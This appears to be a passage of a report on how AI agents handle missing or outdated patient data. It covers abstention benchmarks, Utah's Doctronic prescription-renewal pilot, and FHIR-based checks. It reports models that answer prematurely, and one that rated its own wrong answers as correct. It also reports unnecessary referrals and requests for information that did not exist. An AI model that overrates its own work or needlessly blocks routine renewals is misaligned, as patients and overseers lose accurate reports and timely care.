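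Another 18 answers were wrong because the model reacted to the fact that data were missing. In one case, GPT-5.2 counted 7 points on a newborn's Apgar score without the muscle tone rating, which can add at most 2 more. A score of 7 is already normal, so the missing rating couldn't change the result, but the model answered that it couldn't determine it.

A doctor might defend Gemini's answer, since three abnormal results out of four may well have been unlikely. The correct answer in ClinDet-Bench depends on whether a missing value *could* change the result, but doctors often have to act on what is probable, so some of the "wrong" answers would have been reasonable clinical judgments. However, a doctor who reads only "not met" can't tell that half the laboratory work is missing, and might order the tests if they knew.

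Asking the models to check their own answers didn't help. In a separate session, o3-pro rated all 32 of its plain-prompt answers to the undeterminable cases as correct, although only 11 were. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The researchers assumed that people could in theory get every case right, so they didn't test any doctors.

### Tests that offer only an answer or abstention

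Most research on this problem assumes that a model should abstain whenever information is missing. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a test called MedAbstain from about 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added "abstain" option, one with the most important fact removed, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose and removed the facts.

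The researchers measured uncertainty with a method called conformal prediction, which builds a set of plausible answers to each question. In its simplest form, each option *y* gets the score

score(*y*) = 1 − *p*(*y*)

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model assigns to that option. The method uses 30% of the questions to find a cutoff that keeps the right answer in the set about 90% of the time. For the other questions, it keeps every option with a score at or below the cutoff. A confident model ends up with one option in the set, and an uncertain one with several.

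Adding "abstain" as an option usually enlarged these sets more than removing a key fact did. Machcha and colleagues take this as evidence that the option to abstain makes models more uncertain and therefore safer. Part of the effect is probably arithmetic, because a longer list of options allows a larger set. In one series of runs, GPT-4o-mini's average set grew from 5.71 to 6.71 options after the researchers added one option.

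The abstention rates are more informative. On one of the two question sets, the four GPT models never abstained, even when a key fact was missing, partly because the basic prompt told them that one option was correct and to make their "best effort" to select it. In one setup, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 66% of the questions that lacked a key fact, but also on 56% of the complete ones. A clinic that looked only at the 66% might think the model was good at noticing gaps. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

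Machcha and colleagues also had people review 49 questions with a missing fact. The reviewers thought a medical expert would abstain on 38 of them, but the Qwen models under review abstained on only five of those. The models also abstained twice when the reviewers saw no need.

Other tests remove the correct answer from the list of options instead of a fact from the question. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, found that models rarely chose "I abstain" even when the question itself was hidden. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the correct answer was missing, the models picked one of the remaining options 53% to 82% of the time, although they were allowed to abstain. A prompt that encouraged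 caution lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. It barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions, except that Grok 3 got more of them wrong.

Those results show that models have trouble rejecting a bad set of options, which isn't quite the same as noticing that patient data are missing. Handler and colleagues tested models on questions closer to those in a clinic: 861 open-ended health questions, some of which lacked information that doctors considered necessary. Depending on the model, they answered these incomplete questions prematurely 5% to 36% of the time when the question sounded urgent and 73% to 96% of the time when it sounded low-risk. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with no other context, and Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes and advice.

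Mrs. Lind's request for more of her blood thinner also sounds routine. If the pattern holds for renewals, a model is most likely to go ahead without asking on the kind of request that a clinic would want to automate. The cautious prompt lowered the rate of premature answers across all 861 questions by only 4 to 8 percentage points. It didn't make the models ask more questions when they already had enough information.

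### Separating questions from handovers

A test that lets an agent only answer or abstain can't show what should happen after it abstains. Suppose one agent declines to renew Mrs. Lind's apixaban because it doesn't know the strength on her newest bottle, and another declines because she reports black stools, a possible sign of bleeding. One question to her could settle the first case, but the second needs a doctor. Both agents would get the same score for abstaining, and so would an agent that sent her to a doctor just to find out the strength on the label.

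Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave models all three choices: name a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. They took 50 invented patients from a public set of diagnostic cases and showed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each patient's information, which produced 200 situations. The models weren't told whether any information was hidden, or how much.

If the model chose to ask, it picked one question from a list of those whose answers were still hidden. Software then supplied the answer from the patient's file, and the model had to decide or defer. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra faced the same 200 situations.

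At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the situations. Even with all the information available, they disagreed on 37 of the 50 patients. Qwen asked for more information in 80% of situations at the lowest information level and in half of them at the highest, when it already had all the available information. Gemini named a diagnosis 92% of the time once it had three-quarters of the information. GPT deferred more often than Gemini.

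The disagreement shows that a clinic could get quite different behavior by changing models, but it doesn't show which model behaved best. The cases come with correct diagnoses, but nobody has established when a good clinician would have asked or deferred. Yang and Wu also used different settings, turning off GPT's extra reasoning but leaving the other two models at their providers' defaults.

#### Better questions, but not clearly better answers

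Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions. In each of the 105 situations where it asked and information was available, they compared its question with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen named a diagnosis 71 times after the answer to its own question, 46 of them correctly, and 60 times after the answer to the random question, 40 of them correctly.

Qwen made 11 more diagnoses with its own questions than with random ones, six right and five wrong. The accuracy of the diagnoses it made was almost the same, at 65% with its own questions and 67% with random ones. The information affected how often Qwen made a diagnosis more clearly than how often its diagnoses were right.

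Yang and Wu call even the effect on willingness inconclusive, because it barely reached significance in one statistical test and narrowly missed it in another. They drew only one random question per situation, and in 24 of the 105 situations it was the question Qwen had chosen. Still, the result gives reason to be careful about judging an agent by how often a question lets it finish the job. Mrs. Lind's agent could ask which pharmacy she uses, get a clear reply and go ahead with the wrong dose.

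A question is useful if its answer could change the decision. Whether Mrs. Lind has diabetes can't change her risk category in the version of the case where she had a stroke, but it is the only question that matters in the version where she didn't. ClinDet-Bench identifies which missing data matter but doesn't let the model ask for them. Yang and Wu let the model ask but didn't mark which answers could change the diagnosis. A test that did both would show whether agents ask useful questions.

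#### The price of a third choice

For Qwen alone, Yang and Wu repeated the 200 situations with only two choices, deciding or abstaining. Their published percentages work out to these counts:

| Outcome | Two choices | Three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the third choice, Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. It deferred or diagnosed correctly in 14 of the 32 situations in which it had been wrong with two choices, but new errors in other situations offset most of that improvement. It also made correct diagnoses in 15 situations in which it had abstained with two choices.

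Part of the loss comes from Qwen asking for information that didn't exist. In 25 of the 92 situations without a diagnosis, Qwen already had the whole file but asked for more, and the rules of the test ended the attempt there. In a clinic, the patient could reply that she had nothing to add, and the agent could then decide. Gemini and GPT rarely made such requests, so they might lose less from having a third choice, but Yang and Wu didn't run the comparison on them.

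Whether fewer correct diagnoses are an acceptable trade-off depends on the harm caused by errors and delays and the value of doctors' time. Giving an agent more choices doesn't ensure that it chooses well.

### Checking whether the records can answer the question

An agent that searches for records needs to know whether it has found enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question *Q* and a set of retrieved texts *C* as having sufficient context if some answer *A′* is plausible given the information in *C*. Unlike the attribution check by Rashkin and colleagues, a sufficiency check needs no finished answer, so software can run it before the agent drafts one.

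When the retrieved texts support several answers, they are sufficient only if they also show which one applies. If the agent finds two undated orders for Mrs. Lind, one for 5 mg and one for 2.5 mg, the texts are insufficient, and the agent should look further or ask. If it finds only the outdated January order, the texts count as sufficient, because 5 mg is a plausible answer. Sufficiency is deliberately defined without requiring the answer to be correct, because a system in use has no known correct answer to compare it with. A sufficiency check can therefore detect some gaps and conflicts, but it doesn't detect an outdated record.

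Joren and colleagues had people label whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 115 difficult question-and-context pairs. The labelers judged it insufficient in 52. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the labels 93% of the time. The table shows how five models responded to the 52 questions with insufficient context.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
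| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

These models are from 2024, and the sample is small. Two of the researchers report a more alarming result in a summary written for Google, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025). Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. In the paper's own charts, which break the results down in the same way, the no-context figure covers all the questions in a dataset, while the insufficient-context figure covers only those whose context was insufficient. Those questions are probably harder, so the difference overstates the harm done by the context.

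Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often when given context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that any context makes a model more confident. Some of the drop in abstention is desirable, though, because the figures include questions that the context did answer.

On three larger question sets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. The models had learned some of the answers in training and could guess at yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against abstaining automatically whenever context is insufficient. They predicted wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system abstain when the predicted risk was too high. This raised the share of correct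 answers among the questions the system answered by up to 10%.

Their objection to automatic abstention is weaker for patient data. A model may have learned in training who starred in an old film, but it can't have learned Mrs. Lind's dose that way. If it gives 5 mg without an order in its input, it is guessing from what other patients take. A gap in her record is harmless only if the remaining facts are enough to make the decision, as they were when she had already had a stroke.

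A later system searches again instead of stopping when information is missing. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who asks about a patient's discharge medications, diet and allergic reactions after knee surgery. The first search finds the medications and the diet. A checking agent compares the results with the request, reports that the allergy information is missing and suggests searching for "rashes." The second search finds the answer in a file that the first had ignored.

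The system answered 90.1% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections. The hospital example is only an illustration, and Rashtchian and Juan report no results for medication records.

### Gaps that nobody has flagged

The checking agent noticed the missing allergies because the doctor had asked about them. But a request to renew apixaban doesn't mention painkillers, so a check against the request wouldn't reveal that Mrs. Lind's ibuprofen is missing from her chart.

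The other tests give the model similar help. ClinDet-Bench names the score, so the model can compare the case with a known list of items. MedAbstain lists "abstain" among the options, and Yang and Wu's instructions include asking as one of three actions. An agent could do well on all of these tests and still miss an unflagged gap in a live record.

Models have trouble detecting omissions even when they can compare two texts. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a shortened version, and tested whether they could identify what had been removed. They did poorly, and the task became harder when less was missing, which suggests that a single drug missing from a long medication list could be hard to detect. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same models were good at spotting added text, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% for omissions.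 One proposed explanation is that language models attend to the words in their input, and missing text has no words to attend to.

Marking where text was missing improved the results substantially. The "not asked" code for allergies similarly marks a gap in a patient's record, but someone has to know the question exists to mark it as unanswered.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also describes a case in which researchers deleted an important examination finding from a doctor's note. An AI judge that assessed the whole note at once passed it with and without the finding. A system that checked the note one fact at a time caught the complete deletion because it could look up each fact in a transcript of the visit. No such transcript exists for Mrs. Lind's ibuprofen unless someone has asked her what else she takes.

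## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewal

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI agent to renew a prescription, and the agent asks what else they take. It belongs to Doctronic, a company whose website lets people discuss their health with a chatbot and pay to see a doctor by video. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. Doctronic's terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, all parties had signed by October 24, 2025.

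### Which drugs the agent can renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including birth control pills and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Mrs. Lind's apixaban is on the list, and so are prednisone and prescription ibuprofen. The agent can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

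The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) describes further exclusions: injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list of eligible drugs, which includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. The memo also names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, another drug on the list, and proposes that the agent not renew apixaban without current laboratory values on file.

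### One renewal through Doctronic

Suppose Mrs. Lind lives in Utah and asks Doctronic for more apixaban on March 8, five days after her cardiologist halved the dose. She proves her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old prescription label. Her bottle is from January and shows the old dose of 5 mg. The agreement doesn't limit the age of the label, so the agent can accept it. If the software can't read the label or match her name, it gives her a technical support address instead of referring her to a doctor, even if she is about to run out of the blood thinner.

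The agent then queries Surescripts, whose network holds records of drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) cites a Doctronic co-founder's statement to The Salt Lake Tribune that Surescripts connects to about 95% of pharmacies. If the agent finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it must send the case to a Utah physician. This check is the trial's main protection against an outdated record. It would catch Mrs. Lind's new dose if she had already collected the 2.5 mg tablets from a connected pharmacy.

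The query could miss the change if she hadn't collected them yet, if her pharmacy was among the other 5%, or if the cardiologist had told her to split the tablets she already had. A drug that another doctor has stopped is even harder to detect, because there is no newer prescription to find. The office acknowledged in its memo that a hospital's or specialist's notes may show that a doctor stopped, replaced or adjusted a drug whose earlier prescription still looks active in dispensing data.

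The agreement requires Doctronic to verify that it has the most up-to-date prescription information. Neither the agreement nor the memo explains how Doctronic checks the age of the prescription history, how soon a new fill appears in it, or how recent the last fill must be. A long gap since the last fill would be a useful clue that somebody had stopped the drug, but the agreement doesn't require the agent to check for one.

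The agent then has to confirm the drug's name, dose and schedule with Mrs. Lind, and ask what she takes it for and whether it is working. It also has to ask about side effects, other symptoms, allergies, all her other drugs and supplements, recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the laboratory tests she needs. These questions could uncover the ibuprofen and the old allergy that her clinic's agent missed, and she might mention the cardiologist. But they work only if she knows the answers, and the VA patient who needed prednisone would have had trouble with several of them. The agent may also learn that Mrs. Lind had a kidney test without learning the result.

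For apixaban and two similar drugs, the office's memo proposed more specific questions about bleeding, signs of a stroke caused by bleeding, recent or planned procedures, and newly started painkillers such as ibuprofen. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. A patient who has taken ibuprofen for years could truthfully answer "no" to the painkiller question, so the agent would still need to ask the general question about other drugs.

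The agent must also refer a case to a physician if it falls outside clinical guidelines, is too complex, suggests a complication or contains conflicting information. Mrs. Lind can ask for a physician at any point. But the agent can recognize a conflict only if two of its sources differ, so the request looks routine if the bottle, the dispensing history and Mrs. Lind's memory all give 5 mg.

In the trial's first phase, a physician reviews the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist sees that it came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. A pharmacist who knows Mrs. Lind might remember that her dose has changed. If nobody notices the outdated dose, the pharmacy fills the order, and 5 mg becomes the latest dose in her dispensing history.

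### Whether to require the full health record

In its May memo, the office considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain records from a patient's regular doctor. It compared a strict requirement, a recommendation that patients could decline, and no change, and chose the recommendation. On the first or second visit, Doctronic would suggest that the patient let it retrieve the records, or else offer a free video appointment, and would note the reason if the patient refused both.

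The main argument against a strict requirement was that it would limit access. By one estimate cited in the memo, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them would have no record to retrieve. The office also pointed out that other prescribers often work with little information. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file. But that refill covers only 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and the pharmacist may know the patient. The office conceded that such comparisons were "not a complete defense" of Doctronic, and that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the trial is for.

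Two of its other reasons are weaker. It argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record mattered most, but then proposed laboratory and physician checks for several drugs still on the list. It also relied on physicians reviewing every renewal, which the trial is designed to phase out.

A later set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, lists "improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among the changes to the trial, without details. Doctronic has the means to do more. *Doctronic*, a page on the website of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, carries the company's description of a service that gathers a person's records from health networks nationwide, but it doesn't mention renewals. A full record could still contain errors, since medication lists in doctors' own systems are often wrong. Its main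 benefit would be to provide a second source to compare with the dispensing history.

### How much physicians review

Under the original agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterward. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second phase, in which the company samples 10% of cases.

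The first threshold has since become stricter. *Doctronic + Utah's AI Prescription Pilot (2026)* (2026), an article by iatroX, a British company that makes a reference tool for clinicians, reports that physicians must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, and the state must give its approval, before that group can move on. This is a clear improvement, because 250 patients on cholesterol drugs would reveal little about how the agent handles blood thinners. Even if all 250 renewals were free of errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

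When iatroX checked the state's register on October 5, 2026, the trial was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request. The state had removed two drugs from the list. The register listed October 24, 2026, as the end of the term. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, with the office's approval.

### What the early results measure

In May, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. After a second physician reviewed those cases, 97% of all recommended renewals had approval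 from at least one physician.

At these rates, the agent would have renewed 720 of 1,000 requests. The first physician would have approved about 655 of those renewals and questioned about 65, and about 22 would have had neither physician's approval. Because only disputed cases got a second opinion, that step could raise the approval rate but not lower it, so the first physician's 91% is the fairer figure. The agent also erred on the side of caution, as physicians considered 31% of its referrals unnecessary.

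These figures are well below an earlier one. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had cited Doctronic data showing that the agent matched doctors in more than 99% of cases. That number probably comes from a study described in the company's proposal, in which the agent's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care video visits. Urgent care involves different decisions from renewing a drug that a patient has taken for years.

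Doctronic's agreement lists how often physicians and the agent agree as a benchmark but doesn't set a passing score. For a second renewal trial, run by the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both thresholds, although the two trials may count agreement differently.

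The more serious problem for outdated records is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If Mrs. Lind's bottle and dispensing history both showed 5 mg, the agent and the reviewer could agree on the wrong dose, and the case would count as a success. Reviewers noticed some gaps, since they asked for laboratory results, but they would have had much less reason to question a plausible dose. A better test would ask patients' own doctors whether the drug and dose in a sample of approved renewals were still current, much as the Swedish researchers telephoned patients. The published results don't include such a check.

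The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could correct for any bias in the reviewers' judgments, but it would detect outdated records only if the evaluators had access to other sources.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Using a published risk scale, Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. These results are reassuring about obvious failures, but the company has to report only the harm it becomes aware of. If Mrs. Lind bled after taking too much apixaban, the hospital that treated her might never connect the bleed with an online renewal. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, such as fewer missed doses.

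### Objections from doctors

In an April letter signed by eleven members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial. The board had learned about the trial only after it launched. The letter argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, and that without one, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years."

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the trial therefore already met the standard of care. This is a good answer only for the first phase. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce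 Healthcare.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board in June, arguing that agreement rates alone can't establish that the agent is safe to work independently. It asked for tests of whether the agent misses clinically significant problems. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, which would make the 91% figure too high if the reviewers had it.

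### What federal rules require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Since 2016, federal law has exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must make its recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

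The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends that the software show the professional the relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. In Mrs. Lind's case, the reviewing physician's screen might show that the agent had no kidney result and no hospital records. But an outdated dose is neither missing nor unexpected, so software could follow this advice and still display 5 mg without a warning.

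The guidance is current but not binding, and Doctronic's agent doesn't seem to qualify for the exemption because it deals directly with patients and, in the later phases, no professional would review a renewal before it went out. A critic interviewed for KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) argued that the agent meets the definition of a medical device. Doctronic's executives consider it part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell ABC News whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

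A separate federal rule, ASTP/ONC's HTI-1, covers disclosure. Since January 2025, it has required companies that supply predictive tools with certified health record software to give users a standard description of each tool. The description includes the data the tool takes in and how often the developer checks that the tool is still valid and updates it. In December 2025, ASTP/ONC proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would drop these "model card" requirements if finalized.

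HTI-1 applies to certified record software, and Utah's agreement doesn't require Doctronic's agent to be certified. Even where the rule applies, the disclosures describe only the tool, including how often the developer updates the model. A doctor couldn't use them to find out when anyone last checked the patient's medication list.

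## Rules for checking a record, asking and handing over

Utah's agent compares a bottle label with a pharmacy history, which can reveal a conflict between them. Catching most of the earlier failures would have required a different check. The table pairs each failure with the check most likely to have caught it.

| Failure | What was wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Misfiled pharmacy record in Chu's test | Another patient's drug was in the chart | Right patient |
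| VA mail-order prescriptions | Different drugs shared one number | Valid code |
| Amiodarone reminder in Boston | The rule listed only the old code | Valid code |
| Infusion pumps | The dose limits were out of date | Age |
| VA prednisone order | The newest order was missing | Completeness |
| Antiplatelet reminder in Boston | The service sent an empty reply | Completeness |
| Finnish apixaban patient | The list and the packed doses had the same wrong dose | Conflict with an independent source |

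An agent should run the checks in the table's order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. HL7 recommends that a server return an empty list, not an error, when a search uses a patient number or drug code the server doesn't recognize. An agent that checked completeness first could conclude from that empty list that Mrs. Lind has no allergies. Comparing two sources is pointless until the agent has confirmed that both describe the same patient and drug.

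Ordinary software can and should do most of this checking, because built-in checks often worked better than instructions in the MedGuard tests. When Zhan and colleagues removed MedGuard's checks on search results, three of the four models scored 7 to 16 points lower. For those three, the full set of checks also cut the text the model read and wrote by 31% to 37%, although it added requests to the record system.

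### The right patient and a valid code

A FHIR server gives each record its own number, which may change when someone copies the record to another server. HL7's *Base Resource Definitions* therefore recommends using an identifier that stays fixed, such as a medical record number, to recognize the same patient across systems. The agent should compare that identifier, along with the name and date of birth, on every record it receives.

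The agent has to look at every record because a search filter can fail silently. HL7 advises servers to ignore filters they don't support, so a search for Mrs. Lind's orders could also return other patients' orders. The agent can request "strict" handling, which asks the server to return an error instead, but servers don't have to comply. It can also read the "self" link in the reply, which shows the filters the server used.

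None of this detects a misfiled record, because the pharmacy has put Mrs. Lind's identifier on somebody else's warfarin. Only another source, such as Mrs. Lind herself, would reveal the mistake.

The agent should look up the code in the current vocabulary and confirm that the drug, strength and form match the order's text. It should then calculate the total daily dose from each. If the text gives 2.5 mg twice a day but the code is for a 5 mg tablet, the daily totals are 5 mg and 10 mg, and the agent shouldn't continue until it has confirmed which is right.

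Two systems can also interpret the same number differently. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's prescribing software filled in a default of 2 sprays per nostril for mometasone, a steroid nasal spray. The program that reviewed prescriptions treated the 2 as the total for both nostrils, which is the recommended dose for children aged 3 to 11. Doctors who kept the default for these children prescribed double the recommended dose and got no warning. The program flagged two to four mometasone doses a month until pharmacists corrected the rule in April 2024. In May, it flagged 3,022.

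An agent that can't reliably extract a dose from a record should treat the dose as missing. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* (Kesselmeier, Thalheim and colleagues, 2026) used FHIR data on about 500,000 patients from ten German university hospital centers. It left doses out of every analysis because they couldn't be extracted reliably. The main reason was that the rules for recording ingredients allowed many different formats.

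### How old the information is

Correcting the spelling in a FHIR record or copying the record can give it a recent last-updated time, even if the information in it is old. If another hospital copies Mrs. Lind's January order in March, the server stamps the copy with a March time, according to HL7. Version numbers don't reliably show which version is newer, because they need not run in order. Both the last-updated time and the version number are optional.

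The recorded time of an event can also be wrong. Staff at the German hospitals commonly documented events afterward, so the time stamps often didn't match when the events happened. Kesselmeier and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a patient received a drug before or after a suspected side effect.

Provenance, the history of where information came from, is more useful. A FHIR record can name one source system, and a separate Provenance record can add details such as who recorded the fact and when. The agent should use these to work out when somebody last confirmed the dose with the patient or the prescriber. If it can't find that date, it should treat the age of the information as unknown.

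Re-reading the source is better than estimating whether a copy is out of date. But an agent may have only a copy, such as a list from a hospital whose system it can't reach. HL7 also warns that a proxy, a computer that relays requests between systems, may return out-of-date content even when the agent requests the current record.

### Estimating whether a copy is stale

Let *t* be the age of the copy and *T* the average time between changes to the source. If a change is equally likely at any moment, the chance of one during a short interval is the length of the interval divided by *T*. Divide *t* into *n* short intervals. The chance that nothing changed in any of them is

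(1 − *t*/(*nT*))<sup>*n*</sup>

As *n* grows, this approaches exp(−*t*/*T*). The chance of at least one change is therefore

1 − exp(−*t*/*T*)

The hospitals in the pump study released a new drug library every 28.8 days on average. For a copy that is 15 days old, the formula gives 1 − exp(−15/28.8), or about 41%.

The answer would be different if the hospitals followed a strict schedule, with a release exactly every 28.8 days. A copy made on release day would still be current after 15 days, while a copy made on a random day would have a 52% chance (15/28.8) of being out of date by then.

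Doses don't change at a constant rate either. Changes cluster around hospital stays and specialist visits, so the formula gives too low a figure just after one. An average across patients also hides large differences, since one person's warfarin dose may change every month and another's blood pressure pill may stay the same for years. A clinic should estimate *T* separately for each drug and use a shorter *T* when it knows a patient has just been in the hospital.

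Old versions of records can supply the data. HL7 defines a "history" request that returns a record's past versions, although servers don't have to keep them. The clinic should count only the versions in which the dose changed.

Suppose patients on apixaban have a dose change once every five years (1,826 days) on average. On March 8, Mrs. Lind's January 12 order is 55 days old, so there is about a 3% chance that her dose has changed. If two-thirds of such changes would make the old dose dangerous, the chance of a dangerous error is about 2%.

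### Whether anything is missing

A server may split a long search result into pages connected by "next" links. The agent has to follow these links to the last page. If the server reports a total, the agent can compare it with the number of records it received.

When a search finds nothing, the agent can check whether the search works by looking for the January order, which it knows is there. This is the same kind of test as for the Boston drug-class service.

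A record may also have disappeared since the agent last saw it. Under HL7's rules, a server returns 410 for a deleted record and 404 for an unknown one, though systems that don't track deletions return 404 for both. Deleting a record doesn't imply anything about the patient. For example, a missing apixaban order could mean that a doctor stopped the drug or that a clerk removed a duplicate, so the agent has to find out which.

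Sometimes a record includes the reason for a gap. HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* lets software attach a reason code to an empty field, and HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019) lists the codes. HL7 defines the reasons but not how to respond to them, so the responses in the last column of the table are proposals.

| Code | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| not-asked | Nobody obtained the value | Ask the patient |
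| asked-unknown | Somebody asked, but the source didn't know | Ask someone else |
| asked-declined | The source declined to answer | Defer to a clinician |
| temp-unknown | The value may become known later | Wait, if the decision can wait |
| masked | Privacy or security rules hide the value | Have an authorized person look |
| unsupported | The source system can't store the value | Search another system |
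| as-text | The value appears only in written text | Read the text |
| error | A system or process failed | Try again, then use another source |
| not-performed | Nobody did the test | Ask the clinician whether to order it |

A program that treated all nine codes as "missing" would ask patients questions they had already said they couldn't answer and overlook values recorded in a note.

To find gaps that nobody has flagged, the agent needs a list of the facts each decision depends on. As with the stroke score, it should pursue only the facts that could change the decision. The US label for apixaban recommends 2.5 mg twice a day for patients with atrial fibrillation who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or older, weight of 60 kg or less, and a high level of creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. Mrs. Lind is 82 and her kidney result is normal, so her weight determines the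 dose. An agent with this list would have looked for a recent weight before renewing the 5 mg tablets, and could have discovered the problem without seeing the cardiologist's letter.

### Whether the sources conflict

A match between two lists is weak evidence that they are accurate if one is a copy of the other or if, as in VA's two medication reviews, both rely on much the same data. The agent should check where the data came from and find a source with a separate origin, such as a pharmacy's dispensing history or the patient.

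Two records can also look like a conflict or a duplicate when they describe the same order. HL7 notes that the system where an order originated may send it as a medication request, while another system sends it as a medication statement. If both keep the same identifier, the agent can tell they are one order.

When the sources really disagree, the later date is a clue to which one is correct, but a copied record can have a later date than the correct one. A question is more useful if each possible answer points to a different explanation. For example, the agent could ask Mrs. Lind what strength is printed on her newest bottle and whether any doctor has changed her dose since January.

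Just before the agent submits the renewal, a commit check should confirm that the order hasn't changed since the agent read it. FHIR has one built in, called If-Match, but it protects only the record the agent is updating. If the renewal creates a new order, the software has to fetch the January order again and compare its version with the one the agent read.

### Choosing by expected cost

Suppose the agent has run its automatic checks and still sees a 2% chance that 5 mg is dangerously wrong. It can send the order, defer to a doctor, or make one more check, such as calling the cardiologist's office. The choice depends on these quantities:

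- *p*, the chance of a dangerous error
- *H*, the harm if the error gets through
- *D*, the cost of deferring, including the doctor's time and the delay
- *C*, the cost of the extra check
- *s*, the share of errors that the check catches

If the check raises no false alarms, and the doctor corrects every error that reaches them, the expected costs are

acting = *pH*

deferring = *D*

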